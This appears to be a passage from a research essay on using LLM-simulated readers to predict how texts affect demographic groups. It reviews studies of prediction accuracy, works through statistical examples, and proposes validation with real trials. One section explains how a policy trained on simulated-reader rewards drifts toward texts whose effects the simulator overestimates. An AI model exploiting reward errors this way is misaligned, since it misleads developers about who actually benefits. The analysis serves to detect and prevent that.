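Gao and colleagues also define a version for conditional effects. The researcher asks the model to predict the effect on a person directly, because errors in two separate outcome predictions could cancel or add up, and then checks the predictions against a noisy stand-in for the true effect. In a trial with two equal arms, this stand-in is 2Y for treated people and −2Y for untreated people. Gao and colleagues give no estimate for this version.

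As a rough calculation for text, suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 25 points. A trial with n readers from a group then estimates that group's effect with a standard error of 50/√n. A simulation that is typically wrong by 10 points is about as accurate as a trial with 25 readers from each group, and one that is wrong by 5 points is about as accurate as a trial with 100. But if the groups' true effects typically differ from the average by only 3 points, a developer who knows the average would make smaller errors by using it for every group than by using either simulation.

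### Average effects and differences between groups

Language models have done well at predicting average effects in survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 experiments with 476 effects, and its predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.85. *Nature* published a later version in July 2026. According to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, the model overestimated effects by about a factor of two and was much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments.

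Simulated readers that exaggerate effects won't necessarily mislead a developer who is choosing between texts, because doubling every effect doesn't change which text is best for each group. But if they misrepresent how groups differ, the developer could choose the wrong text for a group.

The evidence on those differences is less favourable. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions in the same project correlated weakly with how effects differed by characteristics such as gender and ethnicity. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects from 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of interactions. An interaction means that one factor changes another's effect, but that factor isn't necessarily a characteristic of the participant.

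Noise in the human data may explain some of this gap. Suppose true average effects vary between experiments with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. A perfect prediction would then have a correlation of 0.93 with the estimates. Now suppose each experiment's readers are split into two equal groups, and the true difference in effect between the groups has a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimated difference would have a standard error of 4, so even a perfect prediction would have a correlation of only 0.45. Predictions with a low correlation could therefore still be useful, but the correlation gives a developer no reason to rely on them.

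*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) cites research showing another problem besides noise in human data, which is that language models understate the differences between demographic groups. In the same paper, a model trained on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments made predictions for new studies that were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's. The training also reduced a measure of demographic bias. These are improvements in simulated answers, and Li and Ji's results show why the predicted effects need to be tested separately.

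Digital twins, which simulate specific real people, also have a mixed record. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* cites a study that built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they modelled.

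Reactions to individual texts are harder to predict. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a test with 1,511 Serbian adults and 56 social media posts. The best model predicted whether a person would like or dislike a post with a balanced accuracy of about 65.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. In an earlier part of the study, more detailed profiles barely helped.

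### When simulated readers supply the reward

If simulated readers provide the reward in training, the model learns their errors too. Suppose simulated readers in S respond to text A as real readers in M do, so A appears to add 10 points in both groups. Maximising the average, tailoring text to each group and protecting the worst-off group would then all lead to giving everyone A. The developer expects an average gain of 10 points but gets 6, because real readers in S lose 10. Testing the result on new simulated readers would repeat the error.

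Even unbiased errors are a problem, because training favours texts whose rewards the simulation overestimates. Suppose the policy chooses, for each group, the text with the highest simulated effect out of 100. True effects average zero with a standard deviation of 3 points in both groups, but the simulation's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points in M and 9 in S.

| Average result for the chosen text | Group M | Group S |
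|---|---|---|
| Effect predicted by the simulation | 10.6 | 23.8 |
| True effect | 5.3 | 2.4 |

The developer would conclude that S gains more than twice as much as M, when S actually gains less than half as much. A developer following a rule meant to protect the worst-off group would then focus on M instead of S.

Training can also undermine a calibration that was accurate at the start. As the policy shifts towards unusual texts with high rewards, its texts become less like those in the calibration sample, and it becomes less plausible that the two are comparable.

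### What validation would be enough

Before training, a developer should compare the simulator's predicted effects with those measured in trials outside its training data, separately for each group and outcome. To justify tailoring, the developer could use the simulator to choose a text for each group, then run a trial comparing those choices with the best single text. The simulator could pass this second test even if it exaggerated every effect. Persson and colleagues expect surrogacy to be more plausible when a simulator has learned from past trials of similar treatments than when it has learned only from ordinary user logs.

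Simulations can also make real trials more precise. *Can language models boost the power of randomized experiments without statistical bias?* (2025) proposes combining language models' predictions with the outcomes of real participants. One way to do this without bias is to use the predictions as the outcome model in the doubly robust score. If the predictions explained a quarter of the variance in outcomes, detecting a 2.5-point difference between two equal groups would take about 9,400 readers instead of 12,544.

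After training, the developer still has to test the final policy on real readers from every group it is meant to serve or protect. Detecting a 5-point harm takes 784 readers per group, or 15,680 for 20 groups that don't overlap. Testing every text separately would take far more readers, but the developer would have to repeat this test whenever further training substantially changed the policy's output. Persson and colleagues' analysis of pilot studies implies that the test should be larger when a mistake would be costly or the texts are unlike any in past trials.
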